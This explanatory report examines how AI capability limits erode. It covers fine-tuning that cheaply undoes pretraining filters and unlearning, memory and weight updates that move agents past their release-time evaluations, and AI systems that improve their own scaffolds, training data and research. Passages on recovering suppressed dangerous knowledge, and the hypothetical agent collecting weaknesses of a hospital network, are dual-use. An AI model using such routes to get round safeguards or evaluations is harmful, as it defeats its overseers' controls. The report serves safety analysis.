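The effort needed to undo a training-data filter is easiest to see in protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids much as other language models learn from text. Biologists use them to predict things like the effect of a mutation. Developers usually publish the weights, and some leave viral proteins out of the training data in case someone uses the model to design a dangerous virus.

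In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested this safeguard by training models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins. They found that the filter worked better in larger models. Between the smallest and the largest size, unfiltered models got much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Models trained without any viral proteins made only 36% of that improvement, but they improved as much as the unfiltered models on other proteins.

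The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on viral proteins. Recovering the lost capability took the most computation for the largest model, between 14 and 24 exaFLOP (one exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ calculations). The range is wide because they checked the model only four times during this run. At 4 dollars an hour for a leading type of AI chip, the computation cost between 47 and 79 dollars.

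For comparison, training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token. The largest model has 3 billion weights and processed about 315 billion tokens, so its pretraining took about

$$6 \times (3 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.15 \times 10^{11}) \approx 5.7 \times 10^{21}$$

calculations, or 5,700 exaFLOP. Undoing the filter therefore took between 0.25% and 0.42% as much computing as building the model. At the same prices, pretraining would have cost about 19,000 dollars.

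This is much less comforting than the ratio $R$ of about 1 for Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia model, because that ratio counted only the training needed to learn biology, not the rest of the model's training.

The cost in dollars covers only the computing, not the work of finding and preparing suitable data. Maiwald and colleagues think this omission is reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public. For dangerous knowledge in text, it could leave out most of the cost. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the fine-tuning runs against O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models would cost about 50 dollars in computing. But O'Brien and colleagues report that the fairly harmless documents for those runs came from a project that cost over 200,000 dollars, including its tests. They think good data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require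 a lot of expert help. Truly dangerous documents might be even harder to produce, although nobody knows how good they would have to be.

The figure also leaves out skill, since some people who would like to remove a limit can't currently fine-tune a language model. Lack of skill is probably a weaker barrier than lack of data, because many businesses have legitimate reasons to fine-tune models and the expertise is fairly common.

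Recovery on these tests is also not the same as the ability to cause harm. Maiwald and colleagues measured how well the models predicted properties of viral proteins, and no benchmark yet links such scores to the risk of someone making a virus. Their result is strong evidence that the filter is easy to undo, but much weaker evidence about what anyone could do afterwards.

### Suppressing a subject during training

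Filtering only withholds material, so a developer might get a stronger limit by also training the model against the subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested this with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, after every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting them. The ordinary steps in between could repair damage to the model's knowledge of other subjects.

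The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model needed to predict medical articles as well as a model trained with no filter.

| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, undoing DETER took 20 times as much fine-tuning as undoing filtering alone. Unlearning after training increased the fine-tuning required by much less. DETER barely affected the prediction of general text, but it did somewhat more damage than filtering to biology, the nearest subject that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep.

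Twenty times as much is still a small amount, since the 2.09 million tokens are about 0.01% of what the model processed in pretraining, or roughly as much text as 16 books of 100,000 words. The growth with model size is more encouraging, but the evidence for it comes from four small models, each pretrained once, and from a subject that isn't dangerous. Glarou and Jaggi don't claim that the growth would continue in larger models.

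The table also seems to contradict O'Brien and colleagues. Their filtered models resisted about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, while Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model stopped resisting after 100,000. The models, subjects and filters all differed, but much of the gap probably comes from the studies' different tests. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about the subject, whereas Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when a model could predict the wording of medical articles. A model may learn the vocabulary and style of those articles long before it learns much medicine. Glarou and Jaggi's further results fit this explanation. They continued fine-tuning their largest DETER model on about eight times as much text as it had needed to pass the prediction test, and it still did worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone.

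Such differences make it risky to compare $T$ across studies, and they leave open how the training needed for recovery changes with model size. In the protein study, larger filtered models needed more tokens to recover. In Glarou and Jaggi's, larger models needed slightly fewer when filtering was used alone. Rathi and Radford, whose work on older language models both papers cite, found that recovery took a smaller share of the original training in larger models, whereas Maiwald and colleagues found that it took a larger one. Maiwald and colleagues think the training needed could plausibly become a serious obstacle in much larger models, but the evidence so far doesn't settle whether it rises or falls with size.

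### How far fine-tuning can take a model

All these experiments measure how quickly a limited model catches up with an unlimited one. If the unlimited model isn't dangerous, a quick recovery does little harm. O'Brien and colleagues' models, for example, were weaker than other open-weight models of their size, so even a full recovery would have given an attacker nothing new.

Before publishing gpt-oss, the open-weight family that includes GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, from August 2025, reports that the fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, one of the company's hosted models. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability in both subjects, the level at which its own rules call for stronger safeguards. Compared with other open-weight models,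 gpt-oss increased the available capability in biology slightly, if at all. These results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning has limits. OpenAI's researchers knew the model well and presumably had more computing power and expertise than most attackers, yet they couldn't make it equivalent to a stronger model. Fine-tuning can restore a missing subject with little training because the rest of the model already supports it. If the model's general ability is too low for a task, the attacker has to improve that too, which is the part of training that takes the most computing power.

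The test doesn't show why the fine-tuned model stayed below o3. According to The Irish Times, OpenAI had removed dangerous material from the training data of gpt-oss. That filtering may have limited the model, or the model may have been weaker overall. Comparing it with an unfiltered version would have separated the two explanations. OpenAI was also evaluating its own product, and its conclusion applies to one family of models and the best attack its researchers could devise in August 2025, so a stronger open-weight model would need a new test.

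### Open-weight models

The price of computing does almost nothing to protect any of these limits in open-weight models. Refusals and unlearning shouldn't count as capability limits once the weights are public. Filtering is better because an attacker has to find material that teaches the missing subject. Suppression during training may increase the amount of material needed, but both methods depend on that material being scarce.

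A shortage of data and skill protects the public only until someone succeeds and shares the result. Models with their refusals removed averaged about 3,700 downloads each, according to the toolmaker's figures. Those models were easy to make. Retraining a model on a filtered subject would take more work, but the result would be just as easy to copy. Everyone after the first person would get the restored ability without needing data or skill. The same applies if someone shares a good set of training documents.

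Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the most dangerous data or to the models. One of their results makes controlling the data more promising. When they removed only some families of viruses from the training data, performance suffered mainly on those families, so the models evidently couldn't learn much about them from the others. Restricting a fairly narrow set of data might then protect against a narrow set of dangers without affecting most research. This would work much less well for data that thousands of people already have.

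A developer that plans to publish a model's weights should treat filtering as a way to make misuse harder for people without expert help, and should decide whether to release them based on what the model can do after a determined attempt to fine-tune it. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss is a reasonable example to follow, if the researchers try as hard as an attacker would.

### Hosted models

A provider that keeps the weights can sell fine-tuning without losing control of the result. Customers send their data, the provider trains the model, and the provider can alter it again before anyone uses it. McKinney and colleagues propose using this last step to repair unlearning:

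$$\theta_{\text{served}} = \theta_{\text{customer}} + (\theta_{\text{unlearned}} - \theta_{\text{original}}).$$

The brackets contain the change that unlearning made to the original weights. The provider calculates it once, saves it, and adds it to each customer's model after fine-tuning, which takes almost no computation. In tests, this lowered the models' scores on dangerous biology again, even when the fine-tuning had used the same text that unlearning was meant to remove. It worked better with McKinney and colleagues' method than with the two older methods, but it restored only part of the original effect.

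This repair would be useless for an open-weight model, because an attacker has no reason to apply it, but customers of a hosted model can't refuse it. If a customer buys more fine-tuning, the provider can apply the repair again, but should check that it doesn't spoil what the customer paid for. The knowledge is still in the weights, so the provider has to keep testing whether people can reach it.

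Filtering also makes the provider's job easier. After unlearning, a harmless fine-tuning order can accidentally restore dangerous knowledge, as the experiments with unrelated text showed, so rejecting suspicious orders isn't enough. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models didn't have this problem, so a provider could concentrate on orders that involve the dangerous subject itself. This may not hold as well in other fields. When Maiwald and colleagues further trained a filtered protein model on data with no viral proteins, it closed about 63% of its gap with the unfiltered model on viral mutations, although the unfiltered model stayed ahead when given the same training. A provider should therefore test each fine-tuned model as well as inspect the customer's data.

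When a provider hosts the model, it can even be useful that filtered models still understand dangerous information in their input. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep such information in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users. A virologist, for example, could then have the model look up information it never learned. The provider could withdraw that access at any time, but it couldn't take back a fine-tuned copy of the weights.

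## What memory and learning after release add

Fine-tuning requires someone to set out to change a model, but a system that keeps something from each session can change during ordinary use without anyone planning what it learns. It can keep written notes, saved procedures or changes to its own weights. As of late 2026, commercial products keep notes and procedures, while updating weights during use is still mostly a subject of research.

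### Notes, procedures and weights

The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes external memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. An agent that has to list all of a customer's payments might stop after the first page of results.

1. When the session ends, the scaffold has a model read the record of it and write a short lesson, such as "keep asking for pages until one comes back empty".
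2. The scaffold stores the lesson. From time to time it merges duplicates, and it may discard lessons that later ones contradict.
3. When a new task arrives, the scaffold searches the store for lessons from similar tasks and adds the best matches to the model's input.
4. The model reads the lesson before it acts, and this time it asks for the second page.

The weights are the same as before, so a copy without the store would stop at the first page again.

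A system can also save procedures as code that it can run. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) gives the example of Voyager, an agent that writes programs while it explores its environment and keeps them in a library. It can then call a saved program instead of working out the steps again, and combine old programs into new ones. *Metis* (2026) compared saved code with written notes and found that code took less work to use, while notes took less work to make and carried over to unseen tasks more reliably. A model can adapt written advice to a new case more easily than it can adapt a saved program.

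A system can learn after release by training briefly on what it has just experienced. This changes its weights, which can affect every later response without the system having to store notes and search them. However, nobody can open and delete what the system learned this way, as they could with a note.

### What assistants and agents keep

In April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on past conversations as well as a list of saved facts, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. By late October 2026, ChatGPT could also use a user's files and connected services such as Gmail. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, though it may be incomplete. They can also correct or delete entries and turn memory off. Temporary chats add nothing to memory.

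Anthropic gave memory to all users of its assistant Claude in March 2026, Syracuse University reports. On 25 August it extended the same memory to Cowork, which carries out tasks for the user. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026) notes that users can't keep memory on in chat but off in Cowork. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, users can read, edit and delete what Claude remembers, topic by topic. They can also pause memory, erase all of it or open an incognito chat, and each project has its own separate memory. Organisations used to have to turn memory on, but it is on by default in most of those created from 31 October 2026.

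These features mostly store facts about the user, such as a job, a preferred style or a current project. ChatGPT's score for factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, by OpenAI's own measurements. This means ChatGPT is better informed about its users, but not obviously more skilled.

Memory for agents matters more for capability limits because the notes are about how to do the work. Anthropic opened it to developers in April 2026, as *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* announced, and by May was also testing what it calls dreaming. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, Claude reads an agent's notes and records of past sessions, then writes a new set of notes that merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds new insights. The old set stays intact, so the developer can reject the new one.

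### The same model with and without memory

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent with a growing "playbook" of lessons on AppWorld, the simulated applications that Kim and colleagues also used. One call to the model attempts a task, another criticises the attempt, and a third turns the criticism into short entries, which ordinary code adds to the playbook. DeepSeek-V3.1 handled all three calls, so no stronger model supplied the lessons. The agent's average score rose from 42.4% without a playbook to 59.4% with one compiled from separate practice tasks. It still reached 57.2% when it was not given the correct answers to the practice tasks and learned only from signals such as whether its code ran.

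Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, ran a similar experiment at IBM on six models. Each model practised on AppWorld and wrote one to three lessons about every attempt. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 290 lessons from 147 practice attempts and merged them into 191 notes. The table shows the share of new tasks each model completed.

| Model | No notes | All its notes | Best set tried |
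|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.5% | not run | 94.6% |
| GLM-5 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 63.4% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.9% | 51.2% | 55.4% |

The last column slightly overstates the benefit of memory, because the researchers chose the best set using the same tasks on which they report results. They treat differences of fewer than about five tasks, or three percentage points, as noise. DeepSeek and GPT-OSS still improved clearly, and Opus probably did too. GPT-OSS did best with about 29 selected notes per task, perhaps because a weaker model has more trouble picking out the relevant ones.

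Both experiments scored one attempt per task, so they can't directly separate elicitation from expansion, though one result strongly hints at elicitation. When Jayaram and colleagues repeated identical runs of DeepSeek, about 32 of the 168 tasks changed from success to failure or the reverse. With the notes, DeepSeek solved a net 16 more tasks, so its whole gain could have come from tasks it already solved some of the time.

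The results by difficulty fit this reading. AppWorld groups variations of a task into scenarios, and an agent completes a scenario only if it gets every variation right. With its notes, DeepSeek completed 93.8% of medium scenarios, up from 62.5%. GPT-OSS completed 9.5% of hard scenarios, up from 4.8%. Jayaram and colleagues advise companies to expect memory to turn near-misses into successes, but not to enable a model to do tasks it otherwise can't do at all.

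### Writing notes and using them

A model might gain little from memory because it writes poor notes or because it uses good notes badly. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* by having one model write lessons and skills for another, on software repairs and two other sets of tasks.

How much the lessons helped depended far more on which model used them than on which model wrote them. The best and worst writers were never more than 3.1 points apart, and lessons from Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest writer, helped about as much as those from Claude Opus 4.6. On software repairs, the most helpful lessons added 19.3 points to the score of Qwen3-235B, which had solved 20.7% of the tasks without them. They added only 2.6 points for Opus, which had solved 74.2% without them and had less room to improve.

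They also added only 4.4 points for Qwen3-32B, which had solved 3.6% and had plenty of room to improve. On the SkillsBench test, this model loaded a saved skill in 25% of its attempts, and when it did, it followed the instructions 14% of the time. The figures for Opus were 96% and 76%.

GPT-OSS-120B solved none of the SkillsBench tasks in one pass without lessons, and up to 7% with lessons. This looks more like expansion than anything in the AppWorld results, although the model might have solved some of the tasks without lessons if it had been given more attempts.

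Notes can also move between models. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) reports that other models could use a memory that one model had built, without rebuilding it. A customer could therefore have a cheap open-weight model practise a task and then give its notes to a stronger hosted model. Monitoring only what the hosted model writes down would miss notes made this way.

### Whether lessons carry over

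A lesson that helps on the task that produced it may be useless on the next one. Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, had one model practise on six benchmarks, using six methods of writing skills. They then froze each skill and tried it on new tasks of the same kind. If $G$ is the gain over the same agent without a skill, in percentage points, then

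$$\text{retention} = G_{\text{test}} - G_{\text{train}}.$$

A skill that adds 12 points in practice and 5 on new tasks has a retention of −7. Of the 36 skills, 21 helped in practice. Five of those kept their whole gain on new tasks, 13 kept part, and 3 kept none. In 10 of the 36 cases, the agent did worse on new tasks with the skill than without it.

The most common problem was that a method turned the fix for one failure into a rule for every task. One skill included an instruction to create a summary file when a task required one. After a later round of practice, the instruction was to always create one. That edit raised the practice score by 5 points but lowered the score on new tasks by 5.

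Piao and colleagues got better results by saving only general guidance on how to write a skill and having the model write a new skill for each task. This method beat every existing one on all six benchmarks, although the agent could also check its work and retry once. But they tested the agent on new spreadsheets after it had practiced on spreadsheets, and on new bug fixes after it had practiced on bug fixes, so their results are no evidence that a year of working on spreadsheets would make an agent better at hacking.

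### When memory makes a system worse

One of the most common lessons in the IBM experiment was wrong. Several attempts had independently led the model to the rule that it should keep requesting pages until one contained fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the real default was 5. When it received five items, it concluded that it had reached the last page and missed the rest, so it failed a task it had completed without notes. Counting the attempts that support a lesson therefore doesn't show whether the lesson is correct.

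Notes can also deteriorate as a model rewrites them. Zhang and colleagues found that one system scored 66.7% when its notes had grown to 18,282 tokens. At the next step the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and the score fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had achieved without notes. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hippo*, found that letting notes accumulate without condensing them also caused problems, because the notes helped at first but eventually made the agent perform worse than one with no memory.

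Even a good note helps only if the scaffold finds it. In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026), accuracy on questions about long conversations varied by about 20 points depending on the search method, but by only 3 to 8 points depending on how the notes were written.

Learning from experience also depends on knowing whether an attempt succeeded. Zhang and colleagues' agent labelled items in financial reports and learned as it went. Its accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7% with access to the correct labels, but fell to 67.3% without them. This supports the expectation that AI systems will exceed their limits on programming sooner than their limits on work whose results are slow or hard to judge.

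### A rejected expense claim

Jayaram and colleagues also describe a case from watsonx Orchestrate, IBM's platform for business assistants. An assistant had to file an expense claim with a receipt in HEIC, an image format. It called the submission tool before converting the receipt, and ended up calling it twice. The software generated a lesson from this, to convert unsupported receipts first. When another employee's claim included a TIFF image, the assistant converted the image to PDF and submitted the claim once.

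This assistant got past its mistake within one session, so testing a fresh copy would have revealed most of what it could do. But suppose the tool had accepted the HEIC file and the accounts department had rejected the claim three days later. The assistant would record the reason and, a week after its first attempt, file a similar claim correctly. If a tester gave a fresh copy 128 attempts at that claim, all 128 could fail because nothing during a session reveals the problem, even though a one-sentence explanation would have made every attempt succeed.

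Judged by repeated attempts, this is expansion, although the assistant could already convert files and lacked only a fact about one company's accounts department. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of work on memory and skills, compares such aids to a shopping list, which replaces the hard task of recalling what to buy with the easy task of reading it, without enlarging anyone's memory. On this view, the system gets more done while the model's own ability stays the same.

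That is reassuring for a limit on general skill, but facts about a particular job can be dangerous too. Someone breaking into a hospital's network needs to know which computers run outdated software and when staff check the logs. An agent could collect these facts over several weeks, and a one-day test on an unfamiliar network would not show what it could do with them.

### Learning that changes the weights

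Notes take up space in the model's input and help only when the scaffold retrieves them, so researchers want systems to learn from experience by updating their weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduced SEAL, a method in which a model reads a passage, writes its own training material about it and trains on that material. SEAL rewards the model when the material improves its answers, so the model learns to write better training material.

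The main obstacle to learning after release is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned before when it learns something new. Each weight contributes to many abilities, so changing it for a new task can damage old ones. Suppose an old task requires two weights to add up to 10, and they are currently 4 and 6. A new task requires the first weight to be 7. Training on the new task alone changes the 4 to 7, so the sum becomes 13 and the old task fails, although 7 and 3 would have satisfied both tasks. Training that also included examples of the old task could find that solution.

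As SEAL learned successive passages, its performance on earlier ones gradually declined but didn't collapse. *STABLE* (2025) adds a check that rejects or scales down edits that would disturb the model too much. *CLaaS* (2026) updates a model from feedback on its work and also retrains it on earlier experiences to limit forgetting. It cites evidence that forgetting gets worse as language models get larger.

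Other researchers have changed the design of the network. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) built a module called Hope, whose memory has parts that update at different speeds, and they report promising early results on continual learning. *Delta N-gram* (2026) describes a way to write new facts into memory tables inside the model. After one such update, a small prototype answered 16 of 16 questions about new facts, compared with 2 of 16 when its memory was empty. It lost this ability when the researchers switched its training to raw text. Learning a job would also require much more than remembering 16 facts.

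No widely used general-purpose assistant is publicly known to change its weights as customers use it. The memory features of ChatGPT and Claude store their records outside the model. OpenAI may train later models on personal users' chats unless those users opt out, but it can test those models before releasing them.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) suggests another reason for the delay besides forgetting. A company that changes a model's weights can no longer rely on its benchmark results, security reviews and outside approvals, because they all refer to the old weights. The paper proposes updates that leave the released file unchanged. That may suit the company, but an inspector who compared the file before and after an update would find no difference, even though the model had learned something new.

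Continual learning could also undo limits built into a model's weights. McKinney and colleagues found that fine-tuning on unrelated text could bring back knowledge that older unlearning methods had suppressed. A model that trained on its daily work might recover such knowledge without anyone ordering the training or noticing the result.

### Memory controls and what they cost

Starting every session without memory of earlier ones keeps the system as its developer tested it, but customers lose the benefit of that memory. On the AppWorld benchmark, memory let DeepSeek-V3.2 complete almost one more task in ten. Milder controls keep more of this benefit but hold the system less closely to its limits at release.

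If each note expires after, say, six months, a system can't build up more than six months of experience. The main drawback is that rare but valuable lessons may expire before the agent needs them again. Of DeepSeek's 191 notes, 144 came from a single lesson each, and condensing the collection into 12 general rules shrank the gain from 9.5 points to 2.9. Expiry has to cover the notes as well as the conversations behind them, because OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that deleting a chat may leave behind a memory made from it.

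Notes are easier to inspect than weights because people can read them, but predicting their effect is harder. The faulty rule about page limits looked sensible. When Piao and colleagues had a language model judge skills by reading them, it ranked finished skills much as the tests did but predicted the effect of single edits poorly. An inspector would probably notice instructions for making a virus, but could more easily miss a few hundred harmless-looking tips that together made an agent good at breaking into networks. Inspection also reduces privacy. A company that buys Claude for its staff can't open an individual employee's memories in the settings, but its administrators can export them along with the staff's conversations.

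Copies of a system can pool what they learn, which is one of the main reasons to expect limits on programming to fail quickly. Keeping each user's memory separate stops this, but then every customer's agent has to make the same mistakes for itself. Users can also get around the separation by copying their notes and sharing them. Anthropic even offers an experimental feature for moving memories between Claude and other companies' assistants.

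These controls apply only to memory that the provider runs. A customer with direct access to a model can save text and send it back with the next request, and IBM has published its memory software for anyone to use. Only the provider of a hosted model can screen that text as it arrives, so the developer of an open-weight model can't treat starting each session without memory as a limit on what the model can do.

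## What limited systems contribute to their successors

A capability limit applies to one system, which may help to build another without that limit. The first system need not be as capable as the second. Similarly, the engineers who built Deep Blue, the first computer to beat a reigning world chess champion in a match, could not have beaten him themselves.

An AI system can rewrite its own scaffold, or it can contribute to a later model by writing training data, writing training code, or doing the underlying research. Researchers have published experiments on scaffolds and training data, but most of the evidence on code and research comes from the companies that build the systems.

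### Rewriting its own scaffold

In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a strong model improved the scaffolds of weaker ones. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, removed the stronger model and had three models each improve their own scaffold. The process repeats these steps:

1. The agent attempts a set of practice tasks, and the benchmark's own checking program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure.
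2. Failures with the same apparent cause go into one group, such as runs that ended without producing the required file.
3. The same model, working in its current scaffold, reads about these groups and proposes several small changes, each aimed at one cause.
4. The software tries every change on the practice tasks and on a second set of tasks whose records the model never sees. It keeps a change only if neither score falls and at least one rises.
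5. The accepted changes become part of the scaffold, and the next round starts from there.

The weights and the checking program stay fixed, so the model can't raise its score by making the marking easier. The table shows the share of attempts that passed on the second set of tasks, before and after the process.

| Model | Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | SWE-bench (software repairs) | AppWorld (simulated applications) |
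|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5% → 61.9% | 34.8% → 40.9% | 45.6% → 55.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8% → 38.1% | 18.2% → 39.4% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| GLM-5 | 42.9% → 57.1% | 48.5% → 50.0% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

On one task, Qwen wrote the requested script, failed several times to edit it, deleted it and stopped. Its revised scaffold responds to a failed tool call with an instruction to create any missing file immediately. With this scaffold, Qwen rewrote the script, tested the output and passed.

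These gains probably overstate what the method would add to a good product. The starting scaffolds were deliberately bare, and a competent engineer might have included many of the same instructions. Results on the second set of tasks also affected which changes were kept, so it isn't a fully independent test. GLM-5's gain on software repairs was one more success in 66 attempts. The scores are averages of single attempts, so much of the improvement may be elicitation, as it was when Kim and colleagues tested scaffolds with many attempts per task.

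Self-improvement of this kind works best for programming. Paul, Quan and colleagues (2026) point out in *HGM-Dual* that a coding agent that gets better at its job also gets better at rewriting itself, whereas a holiday-planning agent doesn't. They tried an existing method on holiday planning and online shopping. After it had generated 4,000 plans, the share of fully correct holiday plans had risen only from 25% to 30%, and the share of correct shopping baskets had not risen at all. About 42% of its changes to the shopping agent repeated earlier ones.

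Paul and colleagues then gave the program that edits the scaffold a record of earlier changes and their effects, and directed some of its edits at the most common errors. With the same number of plans, the agents got 64% of holidays and 67% of shopping baskets right. Poor record-keeping evidently explained much of the difficulty. The agent still needed an editor that could program, so a limit on programming skill would hinder this kind of improvement in every subject, while a gap in the model's knowledge of biology would not.

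### Training data better than its author

Developers usually use model-written training data for distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to imitate the answers of another (the teacher).

Imitation alone does not train a student model to surpass its teacher. A student that imitated perfectly would give each answer to a problem exactly as often as the teacher does, including the wrong answers.

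The result changes if somebody can check the answers. Suppose the teacher solves a certain kind of problem in 5% of attempts. If it makes 64 independent attempts at one such problem, the probability of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.95^{64} \approx 96\%.$$

Out of 1,000 such problems, it would solve about 960 at least once. The developer runs a checker over all 64,000 attempts, discards the failures and trains the student on the rest. The student now has a different target:

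$$p_T(y \mid x, \text{correct}) = \frac{p_T(y \mid x)}{0.05}.$$

Every correct answer is 20 times as likely as it was for the teacher, and every wrong answer has probability zero. A student that learned this distribution well would usually succeed on the first try. People can train such a student without knowing how to solve the problems, as long as they can recognise a solution.

One round of training a student on a teacher's checked solutions turns occasional success into reliable success, which is elicitation. Repeating the process may go further. If the teacher solves a harder kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts, 64 attempts will solve one only about 6% of the time. A student trained on the easier problems might solve the harder ones in 5% of attempts, and its checked solutions could then train a third model. AlphaGo's games against itself worked in a similar way, with the rules of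 Go determining the winner.

Actual gains can be much smaller than the calculation suggests. *CoTrace* (2026) describes an experiment that alternated between training a model with 9 billion weights on records of its own successful command-line work and improving the model's scaffold. The model went from solving 78 of 102 tasks to solving 88. The new weights accounted for six of the ten extra tasks, and the scaffold for four. A version that learned by reinforcement, meaning from rewards for fresh attempts, reached 90. Repeated runs differed by about two tasks, so these modest gains are probably real. A model with 4 billion weights gained nothing from training on its successes but gained 12 tasks from reinforcement.

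More training data didn't always help. Training on 30 to 50 successes per round improved the model, provided they came from the scaffold it would keep using. Training on 149 to 308 successes from several trial scaffolds never improved the model enough for the researchers to keep the result. Stronger models also proposed the scaffold changes, so the smaller model did not improve entirely on its own.

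### Where checking stops working

A check that is almost always right may still be too weak for hard problems. Let $p$ be the teacher's success rate and $f$ the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts by mistake. If it accepts every correct answer, the share of accepted answers that are actually correct is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}.$$

If 5% of the teacher's answers are correct and the checker accepts 1% of the wrong ones, 84% of the training data is correct. If the checker accepts 20% of the wrong ones, only 21% is. If only 0.1% of the teacher's answers are correct, the figure falls to 9% even with the better checker, and the student would mostly learn to produce wrong answers that the checker accepts. Harder problems therefore need more accurate checks, and they are also where a developer most wants the student to surpass its teacher.

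Tests can check a program, and software can verify a formal proof line by line, but no comparable check exists for a business strategy. Checking also can't supply a fact that the teacher has no way to find. A model that never learned a particular detail about a virus may guess 64 times without getting it right, and a checker could recognise the right answer only if it already had that detail. Like learning from use, this route could therefore undermine limits on programming much sooner than limits on biology.

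### Writing the code

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its shared codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The company counts the lines it can trace to Claude, and software, not people, also wrote some of the remaining lines.

The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure its contribution to progress, because one line may matter more than a thousand others and somebody still has to decide what to build. Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they could produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true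 figure was somewhat lower.

In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude gets a program that trains a small model and has to make it run faster without changing the result. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These figures suggest that Claude is now much stronger than people at optimising a program when the goal is clear and speed is easy to measure. They don't mean that Anthropic can train its products 52 times as fast, because the starting program left a lot of room for improvement.

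Faster coding has also shifted the delay from writing code to reviewing it, and Anthropic's staff now struggle to keep up with what Claude produces. An automated reviewer helps. The company calculates that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website, leaving people to find the rest.

### Doing the research

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs, on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human in the loop). At level 4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that 26% of the work had reached level 4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. None of the areas Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

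IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic built the index by drawing about 15,000 tasks from internal records and grouping them into several hundred categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. Systematic errors in Claude's judgement could therefore affect the result. The rise also doesn't measure speed. If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a small improvement could have raised them all to that level.

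OpenAI announced in the same month that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents did 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour but rarely did high-level planning. According to Spider's Web's *Wyrabia trzy dniówki w osiem godzin. Oto nowy zautomatyzowany stażysta OpenAI* (2026), people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures of activity.

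Outside researchers have found a sharper gap between AI agents' ability to carry out research and their ability to direct it. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. Two papers are a small sample, but the test is closer to real research than most benchmarks.

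Anthropic asked AI agents to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one, and measured how much of the gap between poor and ideal supervision they closed. The agents closed 97% of it in a combined 800 hours of work, at a computing cost of about $18,000, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to the large models Anthropic sells.

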